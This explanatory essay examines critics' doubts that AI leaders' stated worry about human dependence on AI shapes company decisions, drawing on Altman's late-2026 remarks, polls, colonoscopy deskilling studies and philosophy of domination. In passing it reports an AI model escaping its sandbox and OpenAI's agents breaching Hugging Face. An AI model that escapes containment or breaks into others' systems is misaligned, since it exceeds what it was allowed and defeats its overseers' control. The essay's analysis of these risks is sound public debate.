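# Critiques of AI leaders' stated concern about humans becoming dependent on AI, November 2026

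## What Sam Altman said about people's fear of dependence

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, OpenAI is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Much of the public argument about these companies now concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Altman describes superintelligence as still in the future, though he told Axios (2026) in September that OpenAI's models were already "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

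In mid-November 2026, Altman acknowledged that many people fear becoming dependents of AI systems that look after them. Critics, including the online newspaper Sri Lanka Guardian, asked whether such concern affects any decisions OpenAI and its competitors make.

Dependence, in this dispute, means relying on something one could not replace, refuse or bargain with if it failed or changed its terms. People who fear it picture caretaking AI, which provides for their needs and manages their affairs. Someone can expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer, and still dislike depending on its goodwill. A related worry is handover, in which major decisions about society pass from people to AI, whether or not anyone intends it. Dependence and handover often occur together, but a society could have people make every formal decision and still be unable to manage without AI.

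### The remarks at Semafor's conference

Altman made the remarks around the time of "Silicon Valley & The World", the news company Semafor's new conference for technology executives, investors and government officials. According to the Sri Lanka Guardian, he said that people fear becoming "dependent beneficiaries" of AI and wonder what role they would still have. He also raised the fear that whoever controls the technology will gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

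Altman spoke at Semafor's conference in Menlo Park on Monday 16 November, although some accounts place the conference in neighbouring Palo Alto. Semafor (2026) announced two days of events "in Silicon Valley", and the conference page, Semafor's *Silicon Valley & The World* (2026), gives the dates as 17 and 18 November without naming a town. The best evidence is an Associated Press report, ABC News' *What tech CEOs are saying about the saga around Jensen Huang's exit* (2026), which has a Menlo Park dateline and a photograph of Altman on stage there that Monday. Constantin (2026), in *'Heroes have flaws'*, also says Altman spoke on the Monday, and that article went online on the evening of the 16th, London time, which rules out the later dates.

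"Dependent beneficiaries" is the Sri Lanka Guardian's paraphrase of Altman's remark about dependence, and neither Semafor nor press reports seem to have published his exact words. Reporters were focused on other topics that day. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and much of Constantin's report on Altman's interview with Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, concerns Huang, Nvidia's financial guarantees and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

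Without Altman's exact words, it is hard to tell whether he was expressing his own fear that people will become dependent or describing people's fear of becoming dependent. These are very different claims, but both can easily end up as the same paraphrase. The word "beneficiaries" can't support an argument either, since Altman may never have used it.

People clearly do fear becoming dependent on AI, at least in and around the AI industry. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay published four days after Altman's appearance, describes a debate already under way in Silicon Valley about whether humanity should give control of its future to AI, "gently, and by choice". Part of that debate is whether technology leaders accept that humans might end up as the well-kept pets of AI systems. According to a survey of founders' public statements that Parekh cites, Elon Musk worried in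 2015 about humans becoming an AI's pet Labrador, but had accepted the idea by 2026. Venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted a warning about "handoverism" the day Altman spoke.

### Acknowledging a fear, sharing it and promising to act on it

A leader who brings up a fear in public may be acknowledging it, sharing it, or promising to act on it. Acknowledging a fear means reporting that other people have it. A minister who says that voters are worried about crime has not yet made a claim about crime itself. Sharing a fear means saying that the feared outcome could happen and would be bad. Promising to act means committing to a course of action because of the fear. Unlike the other two, a promise can be broken, so outsiders can check whether the leader kept it.

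According to the Sri Lanka Guardian's report, Altman acknowledged that people worry about dependence and about their future role. He had spoken similarly about the public's mistrust of AI on a podcast released in August. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) reports that he told the host, David Senra, that scepticism about rapid change is "probably a good feature of human society". This is generous to sceptics but leaves open whether they are right.

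Another remark, which gentic.news, a small site and not a strong source, attributes to Altman, is harder to interpret. He said the industry has "failed to explain how people stay in control" as the future takes shape, and how they can still have a meaningful life. This remark comes closest to addressing what role people will keep. "Failed to explain how" more naturally implies that an answer exists and the industry has communicated it badly, in which case the fear is a misunderstanding that better messaging could clear up. But it could also be an admission that nobody has worked out the answer, and only on that reading would the remark count as sharing the fear.

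Altman has done much more than acknowledge people's fears about other dangers. *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the world is "right to be afraid" at Dreamforce, a software industry conference, in September. Calling a fear right means sharing it, or at least endorsing it, but this fear was about the power of AI, which is much broader than dependence. Two days earlier, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) had quoted him on "two ways AI progress could go very badly". TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, from early November, reports a similar warning, in which one of the two ways is losing control of the future.

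Altman also shares the fear that a few people will control AI. In the Senra interview, as SiliconANGLE reported it, he warned of a world in which most people lose their voice. He thinks some people are so afraid of AI escaping human control that they feel a need to protect the world from it, and that this fear could help to put control in the hands of a few. On this view, a remedy for one fear about AI can make another worse. In September he told Axios that OpenAI did not want to be the only company or to "suck up all value". In October he described to his staff three paths for AI that the industry had discussed. In one of them, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI models run. He had therefore been voicing this worry as his own for months when he mentioned the fear of an overwhelming advantage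 at the time of the Semafor conference.

Some of his statements come close to promises. In Fortune's mid-September interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. This commits OpenAI, but doesn't specify what event would make it slow down. At Dreamforce, Constantin reports, he said that safety should not depend on what rivals do. If he meant that literally, he gave up the most common excuse for not slowing down, that a competitor would carry on regardless.

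Altman made his most checkable commitment at the United Nations Security Council, also in September, when he said that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control. Because a training run has a start date, one can check whether the case existed before it began. The press summary in webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) does not specify who decides whether a case is strong, and the rule would restrict developers rather little if they decide for themselves.

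Altman's most relevant statement on dependence is a post on X in early November, about two weeks before the Semafor conference. The Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) quotes the post: "People should always be in control of the future." Altman added that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". He also said that OpenAI opposed the idea of reducing humans to performing tasks that AI systems consider worthy of reward.

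This last point describes a form of dependence. In the outcome Altman opposes, people still work and get paid, but AI systems decide which work deserves payment, and a person whose work is rejected has nobody else to turn to. Altman reported this fear and also took a position on it by saying that OpenAI opposes such an outcome. He did not say what OpenAI would do to prevent it.

The rest of Altman's post is a statement of principle that can also be read as the beginnings of a promise, depending on how much weight one gives to "should" and "ultimately". Altman says that something ought to limit AI progress at some point, but not who would impose the limit, how anyone would know that the point had arrived, or what OpenAI would then stop doing. A social media post seems the wrong place for such detail, and Altman still seems to have given up some room for manoeuvre by publicly accepting a constraint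 on his company's main business, because people will quote the line back at him.

Altman continued with this theme after the conference. On 18 November he told the New York Times that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 30 November OpenAI published a proposal for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) covered the proposal with some sarcasm.

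Nearly all of the stronger statements, though, are about control: who steers the future, who has a say, and whether an AI system will obey. Altman addressed dependence itself only in the mid-November acknowledgement, which survives only in paraphrase, and in the X post's one sentence about tasks and rewards. A critic would have trouble finding a promise about dependence to accuse him of breaking. It is easier to argue that he has discussed the subject without committing OpenAI to anything on it.

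### What the public told pollsters

Altman's remark was also a factual claim that other people fear becoming dependent on AI. Polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread unease about AI in the United States, but they don't measure fear of dependence.

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The question was about pace, so someone who answered "too fast" might fear dependence, but might also be thinking of jobs, electricity bills, fake videos or schoolwork.

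In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Altman described nearly the opposite fear, in which humans survive and AI takes good care of them. Someone could be very worried about one of these and not much about the other.

Our World in Data, a research publisher that compiles statistics, compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey, so the unease is unlikely to be due to one pollster's wording. However, the finding concerns people's general attitude and does not separate one reason for disliking AI from another.

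None of these results measures fear of dependence. They are consistent with Altman's claim, but also with hardly anyone having thought about the matter. Public opinion on handover would be more relevant evidence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public. But people can oppose rule by AI without fearing dependence on it. Plenty of people would refuse to let an AI system govern them but would happily let one do their taxes, book their doctor's appointments and teach their children. To find out whether they fear dependence, a pollster would have to ask how they feel about relying on AI that treats them well and that they could no longer do without.

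## The critics' argument, step by step

On 22 November 2026, six days after Altman spoke in Menlo Park, the Sri Lanka Guardian published an unsigned article that compared his remark about dependence with evidence of what people in and around the AI industry were doing. The writer wanted to know whether the fear Altman described affects the companies' decisions.

Some of the evidence concerns money. Iconiq, a San Francisco investment firm, reportedly has 80% of its investment in AI. The writer also presents valuation, the price investors put on a whole company, as the industry's measure of achievement. By that standard, a founder whose company is worth more has done better, whatever the product does to its users. The article draws on comments by Jacob Helberg, who became the US State Department's under secretary for economic affairs in 2025.

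### The argument in four steps

A fair reconstruction of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders of AI companies know that people fear becoming dependent on AI.
2. If that fear shaped the companies' decisions, the decisions would show it.
3. Commercial and strategic advantage explains the visible decisions better than the fear does.
4. So the leaders have not shown that the fear shapes their companies' decisions.

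A fear shapes a company's decision when the company would have chosen differently without it. An executive can worry deeply about dependence without the worry changing any decision. A company can also drop a product because its customers fear it, even if its executives think that fear is foolish. Altman's sincerity therefore matters less to the argument than one might expect.

The conclusion, "They have not shown it", is also weaker than it may look, because it describes only the evidence so far and does not claim that the fear makes no difference to what the companies do. Suppose OpenAI published minutes tomorrow proving that it had dropped a profitable product to avoid making people dependent. The critics' conclusion would no longer hold, but they would not have been mistaken to draw it from the earlier evidence, whereas the stronger claim would have been false all along.

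### Who has to prove what

"Not shown" is a criticism only of someone who should have shown it, and usually the person who makes a claim has to support it. By that rule, Altman has little to support in his November remark, which may only have reported what other people fear. He has more to support in his post on X, where he accepted that human control should constrain AI progress, and in his statement to Fortune that safety must set OpenAI's pace, because those statements concern what his own company will do.

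Another reason to put the burden of proof on the companies is that OpenAI knows which products it considered and rejected, and outsiders mostly don't. A further reason is that wrongly trusting OpenAI could do more harm than wrongly doubting it. Unfounded doubt would expose the company to some unfair criticism and perhaps some delay, but people who wrongly trust it may discover their mistake only when they can no longer manage without its products. The critics also need to say what evidence would satisfy them, since otherwise no company could meet the burden.

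In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Gary Marcus (2026), a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, writes that a Bloomberg reporter asked Altman three years earlier why people should trust someone with so much power, and that Altman replied, "You shouldn't." Marcus agrees. He also emphasizes a long pause in a newer clip of Altman explaining why the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing. A pause is poor evidence of anything, but Altman's earlier answer is a reasonable rule for outsiders to apply.

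For the most capable systems, OpenAI now seems to accept that the burden falls on the developer. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles from OpenAI's proposal of 30 November. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that going beyond each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The proposal refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way of tracking progress.

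Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes too far, because a limit that may be raised later still applies until then. But in the sentences Downes quotes, OpenAI names nobody who could review a company's demonstration and refuse permission to continue, and a company that judges its own demonstration will rarely fail it. Downes's complaint is about control of superintelligence. Neither he nor the principles he quotes address people's dependence on AI that works exactly as intended, and OpenAI has offered no comparable test for that dependence.

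### Whether the leaders know

Few people would dispute that AI executives know the public is afraid. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Altman went further and wrote, "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified", in a post he published after a firebombing and shortly before a shooting near his property.

Jacob Coxon, a former employee of both OpenAI and Anthropic, denies that executives talk about fear for publicity, to make their products sound powerful. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a widely read September post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives use more sensible-sounding language in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance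 that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he also said he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) finds the predictions of extinction absurd but still takes Coxon seriously as a witness. He reasons that Coxon, who spent about three years at the two companies, mainly at OpenAI, can presumably testify to what people there commonly think. But he regards some of Coxon's forecasts as speculation outside Coxon's expertise. This distinction seems sensible, and the first premise depends only on Coxon's account of what insiders think.

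Coxon was writing about extinction, so Jasmine Sun, who covers the AI world in Silicon Valley, offers the critics better evidence about dependence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Sun says that the AI community itself spreads the belief that people who own no shares in frontier AI will have no economic leverage. People without leverage have nothing to bargain with, which is a large part of being dependent. If Sun is right, many people in the industry have this fear about themselves and their children.

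### Whether the decisions would show it

Sun's account also casts doubt on the second premise. Sun thinks the fear of being left without a stake helps explain why so much talent flows into a few labs. The fear has shaped a very large decision for those people, but an outsider sees only someone taking a well-paid job. Similarly, if a company's leaders fear that whoever controls AI will gain an overwhelming advantage, one obvious response is for the company to try to control it.

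So a fear of dependence can lead to the same behaviour that the critics attribute to ambition. The critics can repair the premise by narrowing it to a fear that the *public* will become dependent. If that fear shaped decisions, the companies would make it easier for the public to refuse or replace their products, or to bargain over them. Spending to reduce their own dependence would not count as evidence of that fear.

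Some of those steps would be hard to see from outside. A company that decides against building something rarely announces it, and arguments inside a company normally stay there. In early October, Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to describe one such argument at OpenAI in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. There have probably been others that went unreported. The more companies decide in private, the less outsiders can conclude from seeing no such steps. The critics would do better to look for commitments that lose a company money, time or freedom, because these are harder to make unnoticed.

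Most people at a company can also sincerely share a concern without it affecting what the company does. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't explain what had happened, so the remark can't support a charge against Anthropic, but it does give an insider's view of the gap between values and actions that the critics have in mind.

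David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, has given a much fuller account of that gap at the company. He resigned in October with an essay in The Atlantic. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026) reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* that he also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. He is therefore well placed to describe how OpenAI weighs caution against launch dates.

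Robinson writes that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and so fails to take the care it should. OpenAI's method, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, look for problems and improve the safeguards in response. In extracts from his essay that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) takes from TechCrunch, Robinson argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable. He points to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents.

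Robinson proposes learning from nuclear power plants, which have several layers of backup and plan slowly enough that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. This reply addresses part of his argument about safeguards but little of his argument about pace.

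Robinson's account helps the critics by undermining the defence that Altman and his staff mean well, since good intentions are already part of the account. But it also complicates the critics' case, because it describes people whose concern affects their work, even though it falls short, and so doesn't show that the concern makes no difference.

His essay is about accidents and loss of control, but trial and error is arguably even less suited to dependence. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, somebody notices, and OpenAI can repair the safeguard that failed. No such incident occurs when people gradually lose the ability to manage without a product, and they may be satisfied customers throughout.

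### Whether advantage is the better explanation

The Sri Lanka Guardian's evidence bears mainly on the third premise, and it is indirect. Iconiq's portfolio is evidence of what Iconiq expects to be profitable. Helberg, a government official, may be a good source on what Washington wants from AI companies, but he does not decide what OpenAI releases. Valuation is more directly relevant, especially for a company that plans to sell shares to the public. But to connect any of this evidence to a decision inside OpenAI, the critics need to explain how investors' hopes affect managers' choices.

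Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, gives an explanation of that kind. In *What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (2026), a lecture published two days before the Sri Lanka Guardian's article, he traces how the industry moved from innovating for customers to extracting money from them. He blames shareholder capitalism, monopoly ambitions and hype, and connects this history to the AI boom. He argues that a technology's value to people depends on the rules and incentives around it. On this view, a chief executive's worry about dependence makes little difference, because the incentives favour companies that act without regard to it.

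O'Reilly's remedies include portability, which lets customers take their data elsewhere, and interoperability, which lets competing products work together. Both would reduce dependence quite directly by making it easier to replace a supplier. Critics could ask OpenAI for these, which is more useful than asking whether its chief executive is worried.

There is also evidence from inside OpenAI that predates this dispute. In August 2024, Fortune reported that only about 16 of the some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, remained at the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described people "individually giving up" as the company shifted towards products. OpenAI had meanwhile hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. Even then, Fortune asked whether profit motives were leading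 the company to take dangerous actions.

Gizmodo has published a timeline of what followed. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligence, dissolved when its leader Jan Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded an apparent successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. Its former leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later resigned. Managers decide whether to disband a team, so this is better evidence for the third premise than an investor's portfolio is. But companies reorganise for many reasons, and the work sometimes continues under another name. When Heidecke, another safety leader, was leaving, OpenAI put a different executive in charge of the safety teams. The two disbanded teams had also been working on keeping AI aligned with human aims, and people could still be dependent on AI even if OpenAI solved that problem completely.

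Other evidence counts against the third premise, at least if it means that advantage always wins. The dispute that Lovely described ended with OpenAI's employees forcing its president to retreat, so its leaders have to satisfy employees as well as investors. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a forum summary of Sun's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has strong convictions against selling to authoritarian governments and enabling mass surveillance, and these "translate directly into company policy". Refusing customers normally costs money. This example involves a different company and different convictions, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI and dependence, but it does show that a leader's beliefs can affect what a frontier lab sells.

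Frank Landymore's article in Futurism on 1 December raises the same issue as a joke. Landymore writes that Altman is worried that AI is progressing too fast, and adds "if only there was someone who could do something about it". His point is that Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. Those who think competition leaves such companies little choice would say that the joke exaggerates Altman's freedom. Landymore also reports that OpenAI paused training in September after a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so the company has acted at least once. Both the joke and the pause concern safety and the speed of progress, and Landymore doesn't discuss dependence.

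A decision that made money may have had more than one motive. A ferry operator, for example, may want passengers' fares and also want nobody to drown. On most days both motives lead to the same conduct, so a passenger can't tell which one the operator is acting on. They conflict when the weather is bad and the boat is full. An AI company can likewise be motivated by both profit and concern about dependence, so the third premise can't rest on the observation that the company's decisions tend to be profitable.

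Suppose that a company unconcerned about dependence would release a given product nine times out of ten, and a concerned company would release it eight times out of ten. A release should then raise our odds that the company is unconcerned by a factor of only 9/8, while a refusal should double our odds that it is concerned. The critics' case is therefore weak if it rests on ordinary launches, but much stronger if they can find decisions that a company that feared dependence would almost certainly have made differently.

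Such cases should be easier to find with dependence than with safety. The ferry operator loses money to lawsuits and lost trade when passengers drown, but makes money when the only bridge closes, because people have no other way to cross. Similarly, an AI company has commercial reasons to prevent its models from attacking other people's computers, but often does better when customers would struggle to leave. Avoiding accidents is therefore consistent with self-interest, while making it easy for customers to leave is harder to explain without some other motive.

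Among the people who resigned, Zoë Hitzig came closest to this subject. She left OpenAI in February 2026 because it was reportedly exploring advertising inside ChatGPT. According to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, she warned that the company risked repeating what she sees as social media's central mistake, optimising for engagement at scale. A company whose income grows with its users' attention has an incentive to make itself hard to give up, although engagement alone doesn't amount to dependence, because people can waste hours on a product they could easily replace. OpenAI itself controls the choice Hitzig was describing.

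### Whether a speaker's interests matter

Much criticism of AI leaders points out what they stand to gain, which does not refute what they say about the world. Altman says that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence. Whether that is good advice does not depend on what OpenAI is worth, just as the statement that smoking causes cancer would still be true if a tobacco company made it.

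Leaders' interests matter more when they make claims about themselves. If Altman says that concern for human control will constrain OpenAI, outsiders are relying partly on his word, and it is normal to discount someone's word when they gain from being believed. Discounting the claim means asking for other evidence, which again shows only that the claim is unproven, not that it is false. The Sri Lanka Guardian's remarks about investment and valuation are best understood this way. They give readers a reason not to settle for what executives say about their own motives, but they can't establish by themselves what those motives are.

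The critics receive the same treatment. 爱范儿 reported that after Robinson resigned, one person online proposed requiring everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. A commenter on the forum Hacker News joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI to speak freely about it. Coxon was treated worse. According to Marcus, people made false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and tried, without real evidence, to portray him as a Democratic operative.

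None of this answers Robinson's point about layers of backup. The shareholding argument may work in his favour, because a former employee who still owns OpenAI shares risks some of that wealth by publicly calling its culture broken, while someone who has already sold has less to lose. Disclosure of shareholdings, by former employees as well as executives, would therefore help readers decide how far to rely on each person's word about what happens inside the company.

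### Concern without a say

Marcus raises a problem that would remain even if the four-step argument failed. If fear of dependence does shape OpenAI's decisions, OpenAI is still deciding for everyone else. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on 9 September, Marcus accused the frontier labs of doing something irreversible and very dangerous "without public consent". EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* reports that in late November he supported democratic oversight but said that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous AI products companies release.

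Altman would apparently accept the principle. In the Senra interview he said that "society and the model will evolve together". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, he meant that social choices should steer AI's direction, rather than the wishes of some companies. The dispute is about whether this happens. People do choose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, as OpenAI could reply, and that counts for something. But a person who never uses it may still, through no choice of their own, lose a job to it or find that the local council will now deal with residents only through a chatbot.

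Marcus also wants outside rules. In October he told Fox Business that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough, and that AI would cost lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He is mostly concerned with dangers to safety, and he doesn't describe a population kept in comfort by caretaking AI. Still, his complaint is closer to dependence than those of Landymore, Downes, Robinson or Coxon, because having no say over a powerful supplier is part of being dependent on it, even if the supplier is kind.

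Marcus's proposed remedy is also connected to dependence, because a boycott works only while people can still do without the product. When he called for one in September 2026, most people could have stopped using chatbots with some inconvenience. If people came to rely on caretaking AI for their income, medical care and dealings with the state, a boycott would no longer be much of a threat.

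## What it would mean to depend on AI that looks after people

The test for dependence is whether a person could replace, refuse, or bargain with whoever provides the help. A boycott is one way to refuse a supplier, so it covers only part of the test.

The economist Albert Hirschman drew a similar distinction in 1970. As *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) summarises it, dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave (exit) or speak up (voice). Replacing a provider and refusing it are both exits, but refusing is usually harder. Someone who gives up banking, unlike someone who changes banks, has to find another way to get paid. Bargaining is a form of voice, but it requires more than a way to complain, because the person has to be able to withhold something the provider wants.

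The answers to the three questions come in degrees, and a good answer to one can make up for bad answers to the others. For example, most households could not replace their water company or live without water, but in a democracy they can complain to a regulator and vote out the politicians who appoint it.

By this test, ordinary reliance on tools and experts is mostly harmless. People depend on dentists, for example, but a patient who dislikes one can find another, and dentists need patients to make a living. Caretaking AI, by contrast, might do so much for people that leaving it would mean replacing a bank, a doctor, an employer and a friend all at once, and it might need nothing from the people in its care.

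### Four kinds of dependence

Loss of skill makes a provider hard to refuse, because people who have forgotten how to do something can't simply go back to doing it. Emotional attachment can have the same effect on people who could manage alone but can't bear to leave, as some chatbot users already find. Rival products are little use to them because they want a particular companion.

People who lose their income from work also lose bargaining power. Employees can threaten to resign, and unions can call strikes, because employers need their work. People who live on payments from an AI company, or from a state that taxes one, can't threaten to withhold their work.

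People lose political weight when their government no longer has much reason to care what they want. This can happen even if they can still vote, because governments have also relied on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that no longer needs them for these things risks less by ignoring them.

A person can suffer one of these losses without the others. A lonely widower may be devoted to a chatbot but still have a good pension and vote in every election. A bigger pension wouldn't weaken his attachment, and a course in conversation skills wouldn't help someone who has lost a job to AI.

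### Loss of skill: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while a doctor checks a patient for colorectal cancer. Randomised trials show that doctors find more growths with this help, according to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, but nobody yet knows whether finding more very small growths prevents deaths.

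Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who were used to working with AI performed without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with those from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In an analysis that adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was associated with about 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

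This is a large drop, but it may not be due to AI. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software or not, and the season, the mix of patients or something else could have changed between the two periods. With only 19 doctors, a few who did worse for unrelated reasons could also account for some of the fall. In a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

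A later study is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more across 5,013 examinations. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group became measurably better or worse at working alone.

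The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. For experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish study, the result is compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher. That range includes a moderate loss of skill but not one as large as the Polish study's central estimate, though the two studies measured slightly different things. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it.

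*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Together, these studies give reason to suspect loss of skill in colonoscopy but do not establish it. One plausible cause is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it properly. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about a neighbouring field of medicine, discusses this cause.

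If the effect is real, a clinic would lose more by giving up the software after its doctors have used it for a while. Suppose a clinic finds adenomas in 28% of patients, the software raises this to 33%, and after a year the doctors would find them in only 22% without it. Giving up the software would have lowered the detection rate by five percentage points at the start and would now lower it by eleven, although the software has not improved. The clinic could still buy from another supplier, so it would depend on this type of software more than on any one company.

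### Whether good care removes the objection

A patient under general anaesthetic can't replace the surgeon, refuse the operation or bargain over anything. Few people would find this troubling, because the patient chose the surgeon beforehand, will wake up in the afternoon and can sue for negligence. The patient also wanted a good operation, and has no reason to object if that is what happened. So it makes sense to ask the three questions about a whole relationship rather than about the few hours when one person is most helpless.

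An heir who lives on a well-run trust is in the same position, but for longer. The trustees invest wisely, pay the bills and ignore the heir's opinions about investing. The heir can't dismiss them at will, but a court can remove trustees who steal or neglect their duties. If the law changed so that no court would hear such a case, and the trustees carried on exactly as before, the heir's income would stay the same. But the heir's position would be much worse, because the trustees' good care was enough only because someone could enforce it.

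Citizens of a state that lives on oil revenue can be in much the same situation as the heir after the change in the law. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares such states with future ones that would live on AI revenue, and argues that both have little incentive to look after their people. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

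The comparison works better without that claim. Some oil states provide generously for their citizens and others don't, and citizens with little power over their rulers can't do much about which kind they get. Good care makes their lives comfortable, but it lasts only as long as the oil money and the rulers' goodwill, so the objection remains. Norway is a partial exception. It has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil, and it still taxes its people heavily.

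In the hardest case, an AI always chooses well for a person, including their job, flat and doctor, and the person agrees with every choice in hindsight. If the person could switch the AI off tomorrow and cope, it is just a very good adviser. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong if the person could not cope without it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that something is badly wrong with depending on AI, however kind it may be. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A pet with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

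On Sparrow's view, people must be able to stop the AI when they aren't convinced, as citizens can, in the last resort, overthrow a government. Without that power, it doesn't help if the AI asks people what they want and listens carefully to the answer. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to stop it, so people would be living by its permission. Pettit's test for this is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would have good reason to keep flattering a superintelligence in case it changed its mind.

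Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning would give people grounds to hope that God does not exist. Many philosophers conceive of God as all-powerful and perfectly good. No one could overthrow such a being or meet it as an equal, so by Sparrow's standard it would dominate everybody. Anyone who would still be glad if God existed has to reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

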